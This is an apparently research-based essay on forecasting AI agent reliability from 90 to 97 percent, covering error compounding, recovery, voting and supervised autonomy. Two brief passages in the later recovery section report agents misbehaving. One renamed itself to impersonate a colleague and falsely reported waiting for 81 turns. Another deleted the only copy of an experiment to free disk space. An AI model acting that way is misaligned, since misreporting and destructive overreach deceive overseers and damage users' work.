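# Projecting AI task reliability from 90 to 97 percent, and what it implies for the timing of supervised autonomy

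## What do 90 and 97 percent reliability mean, and what is supervised autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records in a company's database. How often an agent gets its work right is usually expressed as a percentage. Several research groups track these percentages across generations of models, and forecasters extend the trends to estimate when people will be able to supervise an agent's finished work instead of approving each action. The move from 90 to 97 percent is a good example for working through such an estimate.

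Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 supplier invoices a day. Each invoice takes ten steps: open the file, read off the figures, identify the supplier, find the purchase order, compare quantities, compare prices, check the tax, look for duplicates, assign a budget code and schedule the payment. The end-to-end success rate is the share of invoices that are correct after all ten steps. At 90 percent, the agent gets 100 invoices wrong every day, compared with 30 at 97 percent.

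### What a success rate measures

A success rate is the share of attempts at a defined set of tasks that meet a stated standard. The failure rate is one minus that, and both depend heavily on the standard. In a survey of AI work on text-based job tasks, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge whether a manager would accept each response without edits. Across 41 models, 60 percent of responses were at least minimally sufficient. Of the same responses, 49.7 percent matched the work of an average worker and 27 percent beat it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, used the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees, and none of the six models she tested met it. The invoice company must similarly decide whether it counts as a failure when the agent pays the right amount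 but books it to the wrong budget.

A success rate is also an average, and very different patterns of failure can produce the same one. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on the model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An invoice agent at 97 percent might fail each day on the 30 handwritten invoices, which a clerk could take over, or on a random 30, which nobody would know to check.

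Partly for this reason, some researchers use "reliability" to mean more than the success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, presenting their paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency from one run to the next, robustness when conditions change, an agent's ability to signal when it is likely to be wrong, and limits on the damage when it fails. They tested 14 models released over 18 months and found that success rates rose substantially while the other qualities improved only modestly. Calling an agent "97 percent reliable" because it succeeds 97 percent of the time therefore leaves out a good deal that a supervisor would want to know.

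### Task length and time horizon

Agents do worse on longer tasks, so a success rate means little unless we know how long the tasks are. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to process an invoice, the task length is 15 minutes, even if the agent finishes in one minute. By METR's convention, a day's 1,000 invoices are one 15-minute task done 1,000 times, not a 250-hour task, because the company could split them among many workers.

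The time horizon turns this into a measure of ability by giving the task length at which an AI would succeed at a stated rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR with the rate set at 50 percent, and METR now also reports an 80 percent version. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define it for any rate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Let p(t) be the chance that a given AI succeeds at a task of length t, drawn from a defined collection of tasks, and assume that p falls steadily as t grows. The time horizon at rate q is the length t at which p(t) equals q. They put the 50 percent horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at four minutes. A horizon at 90 or 97 percent would be shorter, because an AI completes only easier tasks that reliably.

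A five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for five hours, though the name may suggest it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares horizon with uninterrupted working time. METR had estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours with 50 percent success. In use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was about 42 minutes.

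### Three ways to express the move

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that is 90 percent reliable succeeds nine times for every failure, and one that is 97 percent reliable succeeds about 32 times. Log-odds are zero at 50 percent reliability and grow without limit as reliability approaches 100 percent.

| Measure | At 90 percent | At 97 percent | Change |
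|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 97% | up 7 points |
| Failure rate | 10% | 3% | cut 3.3-fold, or 1.74 halvings |
| Log-odds of success | 2.20 | 3.48 | up 1.28 |
| Wrong invoices per day | 100 | 30 | 70 fewer |

Raising reliability from 90 to 97 percent cuts the failure rate from 10 to 3 percent, which takes a little under two halvings. One halving gives 5 percent and two give 2.5 percent. The exact number is the base-2 logarithm of 10/3, or about 1.74.

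All the rows describe the same improvement, but they give different forecasts when extended into the future. An agent that gains 7 percentage points a year goes from 90 to 97 percent in one year and to an impossible 104 percent in the next. A straight line through Rabanser and colleagues' own data put agents at 100 percent reliability within three years. They rejected that projection and instead expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 90 to 99 percent takes roughly as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. On that view, the move from 90 to 97 percent covers slightly more than half of the first tenfold cut. They present this expectation as their judgment, not a measurement.

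Log-odds avoid the ceiling too, and they have some evidence behind them. Both METR and the group around Mertens, at MIT, fit their data with a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here α stands for how capable the AI is and β for how sharply its performance falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues compared leading models from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025 and found that the slope, β, had hardly changed, while the whole curve had shifted up. Progress had added about the same amount of log-odds to short tasks and long ones. The same gain in log-odds produces very different gains in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. A gain of 1.28 raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 78 percent, from 90 to 97, or from 97 to just over 99. Steady progress in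 log-odds can therefore look like a sharp slowdown to a forecaster who tracks only percentages near the top of the scale.

Halvings of the failure rate and gains in log-odds are nearly equivalent measures of progress when reliability is close to 100 percent, but they differ more at lower levels, where many trends start. Suppose an agent improves from 60 to 80 percent over some period. Its failure rate has halved, and its log-odds have risen by 0.98. If the failure rate keeps halving each period, the agent will reach 95 percent after two more periods. If the log-odds keep rising by 0.98 instead, it will reach 96.6 percent. The data from the first period fit both projections equally well.

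### Who approves what

The effect of these rates on a company depends on how it divides the work between the agent and its staff. Under step approval, a person must approve each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. For the invoices, that means 10,000 approvals a day, which at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours of staff time. Under supervised autonomy, the agent processes each invoice alone. A person sets the rules, checks some or all of the finished invoices and handles the ones the agent can't resolve. In unsupervised operation, nobody routinely checks the invoices, and the company learns of a mistake when a supplier complains or an auditor finds it.

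Until recently, Claude Code users approved each step by default. In early 2026 Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns against 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. In August 2026 Anthropic made a version of this approach the default on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews each action and blocks risky ones, and that engineers at some client firms see only finished changes to the code. It also reports that users had been approving 97 percent of the requests put to them. This figure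 should not be mistaken for a success rate, since Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users were clicking without reading.

"Supervised autonomy" has no settled meaning. NHIMG's trade glossary entry, *Supervised autonomy*, uses it for agents that may prepare anything but need a person's approval for specific high-risk steps, such as releasing funds. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses "supervised" for a level at which a person approves a plan or a batch of actions and the AI then executes it alone. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, comes closer to the sense defined above. It describes handing over a bounded task, staying near enough to interrupt, and judging the result by evidence such as passing tests.

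Published scales of autonomy differ just as much. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator who runs the work and calls on the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4, and at level 5 an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The label "approver" can mislead, because at level 4 the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. This is close to supervised autonomy, although the scale doesn't include checking finished work. Step approval belongs at a lower level, since a level 1 agent that suggests an action must wait for the user's consent.

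Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade how much an AI system can do alone. Their scale runs from a single automated task up to all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that only processes invoices would sit near the bottom of it, even if nobody had looked at its work for a year. It could be at the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues. That scale is more useful for a question about supervision because it treats autonomy as something the designer chooses, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

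### Why 97 percent, and what a forecast needs

No standards body or regulator has set 97 percent as the success rate at which people may reduce their supervision of an agent. Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent first without help from a user, then with increasing help, until its success rate passes a threshold, T, whose value they leave open. The amount of help it needed determines its level of autonomy. An invoice agent that succeeds 93 percent of the time alone would rank as fully autonomous if T were 90 percent, but would need a person's involvement if T were 97 percent. For high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser and colleagues call for 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability. For an agent handling 1,000 invoices a day, that would mean between one error a day and one every hundred days.

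The 97 percent figure still has some advantages as a test case. It is the upper end of what Mertens and colleagues project for text-based work tasks by 2030. It is also far enough above 90 percent to change how many people the invoice company needs for corrections, but a supervisor would have errors to find every day.

To turn such a number into a date, a forecaster needs a measured success rate on tasks that resemble the work in question. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential on some tasks, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI systems,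 its staff found none of the designs useful. A success rate measured on programming tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how reliably a model handles an invoice that the supplier disputes.

The projection also requires the measured rate to follow a trend that continues. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results and not a product of the method. That makes the trend better evidence about the past, but it doesn't guarantee that the next measurement will fit. Extending the trend to a chosen threshold gives a crossing date, the day on which the projected success rate reaches, say, 97 percent.

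Once an agent is reliable enough, somebody still has to decide to supervise it less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, which would tie the decision to the measured rate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) says that an assessment of what an agent can do should inform how much autonomy an organisation allows, but does not settle it. The decision can come well after the agent is capable enough. Anthropic concluded from its usage data that people were giving agents less latitude than the models could already handle. The decision can also differ between actions in the same product. When Anthropic dropped step approval as the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

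## How do small errors add up over a long workflow?

The invoice agent has to do ten things right before an invoice counts as a success. Let p be its per-step success rate, the chance that it does any one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that neither the agent nor anyone else repairs a mistake. The chance of ten correct steps in a row is then p multiplied by itself ten times. For a workflow of n steps:

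end-to-end success rate = pⁿ

An agent that gets 90 percent of its steps right would get only about 349 of the day's 1,000 invoices right. At 97 percent per step, it would get about 737 right.

| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% | 6.6 |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 5% | 22.8 |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 |
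| 99.70% | 97% | 91% | 74% | 231 |
| 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 97% | 2,310 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. Success falls to a chosen level s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is 6.6 steps at 90 percent and 22.8 at 97. The ratio of the two lengths is ln(0.90) / ln(0.97), or 3.46, so an agent at 97 percent per step can run a chain 3.46 times as long as an agent at 90 percent, whatever end-to-end success rate the company requires. That is close to the 3.3-fold cut in the failure rate, because halving the failure rate roughly doubles the chain length when p is near one.

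The same formula gives the accuracy each step needs for a workflow to reach a target. To finish 97 percent of ten-step workflows, an agent needs to get 99.70 percent of its steps right, and for 100-step workflows it needs 99.97 percent. A figure like 97 percent therefore means something very different for steps than for whole tasks. The invoice agent described earlier went from completing 90 percent of invoices to 97 percent. If the formula holds, its accuracy per step rose from 98.95 to 99.70 percent, or from one mistake in every 95 steps to one in every 329. The 97 percent at the top of the MIT projection for 2030 also refers to whole tasks. If a company links ten such tasks, each relying on the one before, each task becomes a step in a longer workflow, and only 74 percent of those workflows succeed.

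A per-step success rate is usable only with a definition of the step, because what counts as a step is partly arbitrary. Splitting each invoice step into four smaller actions would make n 40 and raise p from 97 to 99.24 percent without changing the result for any invoice.

### Two readings of the same formula

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, used the formula to argue that today's kind of language model is a dead end. These models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. However small e is, this probability shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, and LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If e is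 1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, would be right about four times in 100,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions and reaches the optimistic conclusion that small improvements also multiply over a long chain. An agent that finishes a 7-step chain half the time has a per-step success rate of 90.6 percent. To finish chains of 14, 28 and 56 steps equally often, it needs rates of 95.2, 97.6 and 98.8 percent. Someone who tests single steps will see gains of 4.6, 2.4 and 1.2 points and may conclude that progress is petering out, even though each gain doubles the length of work the agent can finish.

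Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps of looking up and adding numbers leading models of 2025 could carry out in one go while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to per-step success rates of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing single additions. The results are also hard to reconcile with an uncorrected error rate e anywhere near 1 percent. Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, though, and the researchers call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

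Most replies to LeCun accept the algebra and dispute the assumptions. LeCun had flagged the main assumption himself: PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes a slide with the condition "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth after an error. A commenter in the online discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* thought that "inner monologue", in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, had already proved LeCun wrong. A model that reasons this way can correct a mistake before giving its answer.

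Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing the formula against a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track has a chance e of going off track, and one that is off track has a chance r of getting back. Over a long run, these moves balance out, and the chance of being on track settles at r / (r + e). With e at 3 percent and r at 10 percent, that is 77 percent, whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000. The original formula gives 5 percent at 100 steps and practically nothing at 1,000. Miranda offers the two-state model as a hypothesis, and it assumes that no mistake does permanent damage. Still, in this model a modest chance of recovery is enough to remove the exponential decline, so the dispute depends on what agents do after they make a mistake.

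### Mistakes come in clusters

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied this in 2,518 agent runs. These included 1,851 terminal tasks, which they class as computer use, 565 software project repairs, and 102 analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and every step in the terminal and software runs has a label. A step counted as wrong if it was a decision that changed something, was mistaken given the evidence the agent had then, and led away from a solution.

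In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when it followed a wrong step, so errors in these runs were not independent.

Clustered mistakes make long workflows more reliable than the formula predicts if p is the average over all steps, because they spoil fewer runs. The effect is large in the terminal and software runs that Rahman and colleagues labeled, where 6,994 of 74,739 steps were wrong, for an average per-step success rate of 90.6 percent. Runs averaged about 31 steps. If the mistakes had fallen independently, about 5 percent of 31-step runs would have contained none. Instead, 1,328 of the 2,416 runs, or 55 percent, had no mistakes, and the other 1,088 averaged more than six each. Run lengths varied,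 and accounting for short runs would raise the 5 percent prediction somewhat, but it would still be far below 55 percent.

Some of this clustering occurs because one mistake causes others. An invoice agent that opens the wrong purchase order will then compare the wrong quantities and prices. Some of it may come from differences between tasks, since an agent will err repeatedly on a task that is too hard for it, even if no mistake causes another. The 11-to-14-fold jump doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Rahman and colleagues had AI models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third, which suggests that a good part of the clustering comes from earlier mistakes causing later ones.

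A workflow can also fail when no single step is clearly wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 588 of the roughly 1,400 runs with no identifiable first mistake still failed. They describe these as diffuse failures, which build up over several weak decisions. For example, a clerk can make ten defensible judgement calls on a disputed invoice and still end up making the wrong payment.

### Do a model's own errors cause more errors?

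Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task in which every step is equally hard. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

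They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model became at turn 100, although the words and numbers were no harder. They call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of mistakes makes more mistakes likely. Even some models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, got worse as the planted errors increased.

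However, versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer held a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at tasks and not just to continue text. The software also removed earlier reasoning from the models' input, which may have led them to approach each turn afresh.

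Most newer agents reason in this way, but later work suggests that earlier errors can still affect their answers. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models that saw failed attempts at a problem produced new attempts that resembled them, even when a label marked the failed ones as incorrect. The effect was strongest in smaller models with public weights, though the leading models also did somewhat worse. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models with public weights answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers, and more than 75 percent of their mistakes repeated one already in the conversation. In both papers, the models saw wrong answers to the same question they were answering, whereas each word in Sinha and colleagues' task posed a new sum. A model may well be able to ignore its earlier arithmetic mistakes and still be influenced by a bad draft that it has to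 improve.

Agents' mistakes can also persist outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original evidence for self-conditioning came from planted histories with no environment behind them. It reports that cleaning the history does harm when the error remains in the environment. For example, if an invoice agent schedules a payment to the wrong supplier, deleting that step from its record leaves the payment in place and may remove the best clue to it.

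As a result, p tends to fall during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) pooled long agent runs and found that average per-step accuracy dropped from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. The last third also includes the effects of earlier mistakes, so the drop doesn't show that the agents became less capable. Still, a p measured at the start of a run, or on short tasks, will be too high for the rest of a long run. The evidence suggests that past errors have a weaker effect on newer models, especially at the frontier, but still have some.

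### What happens after a mistake

A mistake matters less if the agent can undo it. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. Of the runs with a mistake, 30.5 percent recovered, and in 38.5 percent the agent never noticed that anything had gone wrong. When the environment gave no sign of the problem, the agent caught its own mistake only about one time in seven.

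A simple way to add recovery to the formula is to give every run that contains a mistake the same chance r of being rescued:

end-to-end success rate = pⁿ + r × (1 − pⁿ)

If an agent completes each step correctly 97 percent of the time and cannot recover from errors, it will succeed in 40 percent of 30-step runs. If it can recover 30.5 percent of the runs that would otherwise fail, its success rate rises to about 58 percent.

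This deliberate simplification gives a run one chance of rescue no matter how many mistakes it contains, so predicted success never drops below 30.5 percent, however long the workflow. If the agent had a separate 30.5 percent chance of repairing each mistake, and needed to repair them all, predicted success over 30 steps would be 53 percent. The difference is small for short workflows. At ten steps, predicted success is 82 percent with the simplification and 81 percent without it.

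The value of r matters more. It was about 72 percent in software repair and 19 percent in computer use, and the overall figure is low largely because about three quarters of the flawed runs came from computer use. With the same number of initial mistakes, the 30-step agent would succeed 83 percent of the time at the software repair value and 51 percent at the computer use value.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback from the environment. A programming agent can run tests to check whether its repair worked. The software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76 percent of cases but still usually solved the task, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but stayed stuck. Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed a mistake, which suggests that noticing helps little without a way to find and verify a correction. These findings come from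 smaller samples than the rest of the study, and Rahman and colleagues present them as directional.

For the invoice company, r probably differs from step to step. If the agent enters a supplier number that doesn't exist, the accounting system will reject it, and the agent can try again. If it picks a valid but wrong budget code, the error will go unnoticed until somebody reads the accounts. Automatic checkers can add some of the missing feedback, but it is hard to tell from an average recovery rate which mistakes they need to catch.

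Agents can also fail when they have the information needed to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through. These figures show how failures unfold, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents recover, because the study included only failed runs.

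In another released record, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some software was located. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Under the formula, this would count as one or two wrong steps and a long series of harmless ones. But the early mistake ruined the whole run, and no later step, viewed alone, would have alarmed a supervisor.

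A run that recovers from an error may still leave damage behind. Rahman and colleagues found an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. It then finished its task, and the run was scored as solved. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, says compounding amplifies local failures and recommends placing checks where an action becomes irreversible. For an invoice, that would mean checking before the payment leaves the bank, while a mistake in the first nine steps is still easy to undo.

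### How measured chains compare with the formula

Clustering, falling accuracy and recovery have opposing effects, so the formula's prediction could be too high or too low. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula in artificial business systems where an agent has to complete up to 20 related subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and correcting a rejected request. It also tested the subtasks one at a time. Multiplying the success rates on the single subtasks gave a predicted success rate of 41.4 percent for a 20-subtask chain. Across 19 models, the actual rate was 74.4 percent. For GPT-5.5, the predicted rate was about 35 percent and the actual rate was 72.7 percent.

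Part of the 33-point gap between the formula's prediction and the observed rate comes from how the test defines success, so the gap is weaker evidence against the formula than its size suggests. A chain passes if the final answer and final state are correct, along with any earlier results they depend on. Agents could skip much of the rest. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains typically made only 14 calls to the system, fewer than one per subtask. The formula would give the observed rate for a chain of about seven steps of average difficulty, which may be closer to the number that had to go right. Wan and colleagues also left out chains that no model passed, and including them lowers the rate to 61 percent.

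The failures were also concentrated in one step. In 77 percent of the failed runs among the remaining chains, the agent made all the required changes correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer. Using a single p for every step would hide this pattern. Fixing the last step would improve such an agent far more than making all 20 steps slightly better.

Other chains do worse than predicted. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0 percent, but the model succeeded on only 22.2 percent. The paper attributes such shortfalls to positively correlated errors, with agents persisting in their mistakes. Persistence can't fully explain the shortfall, because the formula already treats every mistake as fatal. Mistakes must also become more frequent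 as tasks get longer.

The same paper has evidence of this. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed to complete even the first subtask in 1 percent of short tasks and 25 percent of the longest, so a longer assignment evidently made the beginning harder too. Still, the ten models' average success fell less than the formula predicts. It went from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, where compounding would have left it somewhere in the 30s. On the longest tasks it was slightly higher, at 52.1 percent.

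Long tasks can also fail for reasons that rarely show up in short ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured each task by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions didn't make the task count as longer. Buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site, for example, takes eight actions. Success fell sharply with length in all four settings, but the drop came at very different lengths. An agent controlling a robot could be reliable on a single movement and fail completely at three, while web agents could handle similar numbers of actions.

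As tasks grew longer, flawed plans and forgotten instructions caused a larger share of the failures. A three-step task gives an agent little to plan or forget, so the agent's success rate provides almost no information about these problems. Raising that rate to a higher power to estimate success on a longer task therefore doesn't account for them.

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reviewed 1,547 papers on this subject and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that assumes nothing more complicated is going on, so that researchers can look for departures from it. Chen and colleagues found departures in both directions and no general theory that predicts them.

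However, reliability probably does not just decline more gently over a long workflow. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confusion and rarely recovered. Filling up the model's working memory did not appear to trigger these failures. When outcomes are either fine or disastrous, an average success rate describes neither group well.

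Forecasters can most safely use pⁿ as a reference point. It shows why an increase from 90 to 97 percent matters so much in a long workflow, and roughly how much better the individual steps would have to become. It can't establish that an agent has reached 97 percent end to end. That requires testing the agent on complete workflows of the length the company will run, with the same feedback it will have on the job.

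## Can checking and repeating turn unreliable steps into reliable work?

A company can reduce invoice errors without a better model by having a second program check the agent's work, or by having the agent process each invoice several times and comparing the results. Either method could raise the whole system's success rate to 97 percent while the model's stays at 90. A forecast based only on the model's success rate would then put the date of reaching 97 percent too late. The gain depends on how well the checker detects errors and on whether repeated attempts fail on the same invoices.

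### Two routes from 90 to 97 percent

Of the day's 1,000 invoices, the agent gets 100 wrong. A checker that catches 70 percent of errors finds 70 of them. If all 70 are then put right, 30 wrong invoices remain and the success rate is 97 percent. In general:

remaining failure rate = failure rate × (1 − share caught × share corrected)

Perfect correction is a generous assumption. If the agent tries the 70 invoices again and succeeds 90 percent of the time, 37 errors remain and the success rate is 96.3 percent. The checker would have to catch 78 percent of errors to bring the rate up to 97 percent.

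The other route is to have the agent process each invoice three times, and the system keeps the result that at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all three are wrong 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³) and exactly two are wrong 2.7 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9), for a total failure rate of 2.8 percent. This figure is slightly too high, because two wrong attempts may disagree with each other, and the system could then pass the invoice to a clerk.

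Now suppose that half of the failures affect all three attempts, perhaps because the scan is unreadable. The agent gets those 5 percent of invoices wrong however often it tries. On the remaining 95 percent, each attempt fails 5.3 percent of the time and the vote fails 0.8 percent of the time. Overall success is 94.2 percent, and adding more attempts cannot raise it above 95 percent.

| System built on a 90 percent agent | Success rate | Attempts per invoice |
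|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 1 |
| Checker catches 70% of errors, all corrected | 97% | 1.07 |
| Same checker, agent retries once | 96.3% | 1.07 |
| Vote of three, independent failures | 97.2% | 3 |
| Vote of three, half of failures shared | 94.2% | 3 |

### How often do attempts share an error?

Trying again doesn't help with tasks that an agent always fails. METR's GPT-5 agent always failed about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering) makes the more general point that success rates mostly reflect differences between tasks, and much less random failure on a given task.

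Voting among models from different companies may help less than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so voting may become less useful as models improve.

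Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If they had erred independently, their majority should have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model managed 71.8. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

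effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could never raise that above 2.6. Human readers also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. I expect the same is true of disputed invoices.

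A system that must return one of its models' answers faces a harder limit, because it can't be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested pools of up to 67 models and found that every model failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems in a mathematics test, 7.9 percent in a coding test, and 12.7 percent of science questions posed without answer options. Even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would fall short of 97 percent on all three. However, the mathematics figure is based on only 17 such problems, and its confidence interval extends down to 3 percent.

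Most methods of choosing among answers are far from perfect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Picking models that differ more helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that such groups gave fewer wrong majority votes than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

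When wrong answers scatter, a system can also use disagreement in the vote to decide which cases to hand to a person. This seems to work well in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found no case among 530 math problems in which all four models agreed on a wrong answer, but it found 6 among 198 science questions. In one of the six, all four models made the same assumption about an accelerating wheel and answered 2,500 revolutions when the reference answer was 3,536. In Kohli's experiment, unanimous verdicts from all nine models were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

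Repeated attempts by a single model have a similar weakness, because they can produce the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to a question matched more often in all ten comparisons. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct, and most newer agents use reasoning models.

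### A million steps without an error

Voting on each step improves reliability much more than voting on the whole task. The invoice agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time gets each of its ten steps right 98.95 percent of the time. Making three independent attempts at the whole invoice and then voting raises its success rate to 97.2 percent. Making three attempts at every step, and voting before moving on, raises it to 99.7 percent for about the same amount of computing.

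In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to its extreme with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

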